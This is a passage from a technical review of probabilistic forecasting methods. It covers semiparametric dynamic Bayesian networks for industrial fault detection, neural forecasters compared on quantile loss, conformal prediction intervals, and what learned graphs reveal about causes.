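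The networks were used for condition monitoring, which means they classified the bearing's present state and did not forecast its future vibration or the time left before it fails. They had no arcs through time, and the study did not compare them with linear Gaussian networks on this task. The researchers wrote that dynamic semiparametric networks would suit such data better and left them for future work.

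A dynamic version followed in the same year. In the doctoral thesis that also compared kernels, Atienza used it to find faults in the laser hardening of car parts. A thermal camera filmed each part at 1,000 frames a second, and 270 of its pixels were the network's nodes. The laser repeats its path 100 times a second, so a pixel is hot when the laser spot passes and cooler otherwise. The thesis plots the distribution of only one pixel's values, which has three peaks and so can't be represented by a single normal distribution.

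The network learned from one film of a sound part. Atienza then gave every other film an anomaly score, the average over its T frames of the negative log density. Apart from the first frame, this is

−(1/T) Σₜ log f(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)

which is the average log score of one-step forecasts with its sign reversed. So a semiparametric dynamic network has in fact produced one-step forecast scores, even though their purpose was to detect faults.

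Atienza repeated the exercise with five training films. In four cases the one faulty part scored between 112,000 and 238,000, while no sound part scored above about 50,000. In the fifth, the training film showed the part made just after the faulty one, and the faulty part scored below the average for sound parts.

The forecasts scored poorly. With the first training film, the best-scoring sound part lost 2.1 nats per pixel and frame, but the average sound part lost about 25. Parts made further in time from the training part tended to score somewhat worse, probably because the process drifted. A linear Gaussian network might have done even worse, but the thesis includes no such comparison. The structure search gave mixed evidence, choosing kernel nodes for all 270 pixels in the first and longest stage of each film but for at most 28% of them in the last stage.

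Scoring one film took between 142 and 156 seconds, too slow to check parts during production. The group's later *Binned semiparametric Bayesian networks* (2025) introduces two kinds of kernel node that sort the data into bins, so that computing a density takes fewer calculations.

Nobody appears to have published a forecasting test of a dynamic semiparametric network since, though a small study could easily escape notice. In October 2026, Alejandre and colleagues still listed time-sliced data as future work. One practical obstacle is that PyBNesian, the group's software, has no inference engine, as Quesada and colleagues point out. It allows kernel nodes in dynamic networks, but anyone who wants forecasts has to write the simulation themselves.

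### Forecasters without a graph

Other researchers have dropped both assumptions without drawing a graph, and they have tested their methods on forecasts. Rangapuram and colleagues compared a dozen methods on six collections of related series. Their score was the average quantile loss. For a quantile q at level α and an outcome z, the loss is

(α − 1{z < q})(z − q)

so at the 90% level, an outcome above the quantile costs nine times as much as one the same distance below it. Averaged over 19 levels from 5% to 95%, it approximates the CRPS, and lower is better.

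| Method | Electricity | Exchange rates | Solar power | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last season | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.605 | 0.251 |
| ARIMA | 0.059 | 0.008 | 1.161 | 0.268 |
| Remove the seasonal pattern, then autoregression | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.527 | 0.225 |
| DeepAR | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.426 | 0.117 |
| SQF | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.390 | 0.113 |
| DeepNPTS | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.447 | 0.163 |

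ARIMA is an autoregression that can also use past errors and work on changes instead of levels. DeepAR is a neural network that learns from all the series in a collection and forecasts a Student t distribution. SQF builds on DeepAR but forecasts quantiles directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

Linear methods did well on two of the four collections, coming within about 5% of the neural networks on electricity and doing slightly better on exchange rates. On solar power, ARIMA's loss was 2.7 times DeepAR's, but repeating the value from one season earlier gave half ARIMA's loss. Removing the seasonal pattern before fitting an autoregression closed about 86% of the gap to DeepAR, so much of the gap came from handling the daily cycle badly rather than from assuming linearity. On road traffic, the same step closed only about 28% of the gap.

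Comparing DeepAR with SQF comes closest to isolating the effect of the distribution's shape. Dropping the Student t assumption lowered the loss by 8% on solar power and 3% on traffic, and made no difference on the other two datasets. These gains are small next to the difference between the neural and linear methods on solar power and traffic, but that difference combines the effect of nonlinearity with the advantage of learning from 137 or 963 series together, which a network for one plant or one region doesn't have.

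DeepNPTS, the researchers' own method, resembles a kernel node. It forecasts by drawing a past value at random, with probabilities learned by a neural network. A simpler form instead gives the value at time t a probability proportional to exp(−λ|T − t|), where T is the time of the forecast. A seasonal form replaces the distance in time with a distance between calendar features, such as the hour of the day, much as a kernel node would with the calendar as its parent. The seasonal form cut the loss on electricity from 0.230 to 0.060, almost level with ARIMA. On exchange rates, the loss was still 0.020, more than twice ARIMA's, presumably because a rate stays near its last value and older values spread the forecast too widely.

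On the traffic data, DeepNPTS was better calibrated than DeepAR and SQF but had a clearly higher loss. Its forecasts must therefore have been less sharp, like those of the climatological forecaster in the first section.

*A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series* (Zito and Kowal, 2025) models several dependent series by combining a normal copula with a few hidden factors that evolve over time and drive all the series. The model learns the distribution of each series without assuming its shape, and it gave better probabilistic forecasts than popular alternatives on crime counts and macroeconomic data. This is direct evidence that relaxing normality can improve forecasts. However, the model still assumes that the dependence between the transformed series is normal, so the result supports dropping only part of the normality assumption.

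Pretrained models share data more widely. Their developers train one large neural network on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users apply it to a new series without fitting anything. Chronos, which researchers at Amazon released in 2024, scales each series, sorts the values into about 4,000 bins and predicts the probability of each bin for the next value. With so many bins, the forecast can take practically any shape. Dagum and Galper used classes in the same way, but only seven. None of the network studies described here included a pretrained model, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would forecast better than these networks for a plant with 35 sensors and 20 cycles. A pretrained model would have an advantage over the neural network that collapsed after 250 hours, because it doesn't have to learn from the 20 cycles alone.

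### Conformal intervals

A forecaster who mainly distrusts the normal intervals can replace them without changing the model. Conformal prediction, which Rangapuram and colleagues list among the methods related to theirs, builds intervals from past errors. The forecaster sets aside n days that the model hasn't seen, records the absolute error of its forecast on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 days, this is the 90th smallest error.

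If the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This doesn't require normal errors, linear relations or a good model.

Conformal prediction guarantees only how often the interval contains the outcome. For the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², the best linear forecast is always 0, and with plenty of data the conformal 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.99. It contains 90% of outcomes, but it is the same every day and covers almost the entire range of the series. With the two-humped errors and a current value of 5, the conformal interval matches the bootstrap one and is 5.3 wide. Two separate ranges, around 2 and 6, together hold 90% of the probability and have a total length of only 3.3.

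Drift in the series also breaks the exchangeability assumption, because old errors then represent new ones poorly. Using only recent errors helps but leaves fewer to work with.

Conformal prediction can also adjust a network's own intervals. Instead of absolute errors, the forecaster records the probability that the network gave to values at or below each outcome, then uses these probabilities to widen or narrow the intervals. A kernel network would keep its lopsided forecasts and gain better coverage. Anyone who claims that kernel nodes improve intervals should therefore compare them with a linear network plus conformal intervals, as well as with a linear network alone.

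### What the graph still offers

Each arc identifies a variable and a lag, which a plant engineer can check. In the simulated furnace, the arcs into the fluid temperature came from the wall temperature, the deposits, the fuel, the flow and the fluid volume. The researchers could relate these arcs to the equations used to simulate the data, but they didn't count wrong or missing arcs. With real data the graph is less certain. Quesada and colleagues learned networks for the motor data with three search algorithms and got clearly different graphs, one much more complex than the others. The three networks' forecast errors were still within 9% of each other. Large graphs are also hard to read, and the order 1 furnace network had 466 arcs among 70 nodes.

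Some neural forecasters are also interpretable. DeepNPTS assigns a probability to each past hour that its forecast draws on. For road traffic, the latest hour and the same hour a week earlier had the highest probabilities. These probabilities show which times matter, but not which other variables do.

When a sensor fails, a network can average over its possible values. A linear Gaussian network does this exactly, while a kernel network needs a particle filter, so the advantage is larger for networks that keep the classical assumptions. The furnace study had many missing readings, but Quesada and colleagues filled the gaps before fitting any model. They used linear interpolation for gaps shorter than ten hours and an ARIMA model for gaps of around 100 hours, and they dropped two sensors that had recorded nothing for thousands of hours. A simple test would hide some readings and compare the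 network's own averaging with this kind of filling, but none of the forecasting studies described here ran one.

The furnace researchers used expert knowledge to divide the record into cycles and to add the time since the last cleaning as a variable. They report that this variable helped the network capture the trend, but they don't give the error of a network without it. Weng and Doshi-Velez started from an expert's equation, and their simulations favoured their own model.

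The motor study also includes forecasts for hypothetical motor speeds. At a constant, very low speed, the network forecast that the magnet would warm up more slowly than it did in the actual run. At a gradually rising speed, the forecast temperature climbed faster as the motor accelerated. Both results make physical sense, but nobody ran the motor at those speeds to check them.

The package treats the chosen speeds as if someone had observed them, but observing a value differs from setting it. In the temperature and demand network, low demand is evidence of mild weather. If a strike cuts demand by 2 gigawatts, a network that treats this as an ordinary observation will forecast a temperature 2 degrees higher. To forecast the effect of setting a variable correctly, a program has to ignore the arcs into that variable, and the remaining arcs must point from cause to effect. A good forecast score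 can't confirm that they do, because networks with reversed arcs can forecast equally well. Confirming it requires an experiment, such as changing the fuel supply in some furnace cycles and comparing the outcome with the forecast. The furnace researchers suggested that operators could use their network to simulate such changes, but they reported no test of these simulations.
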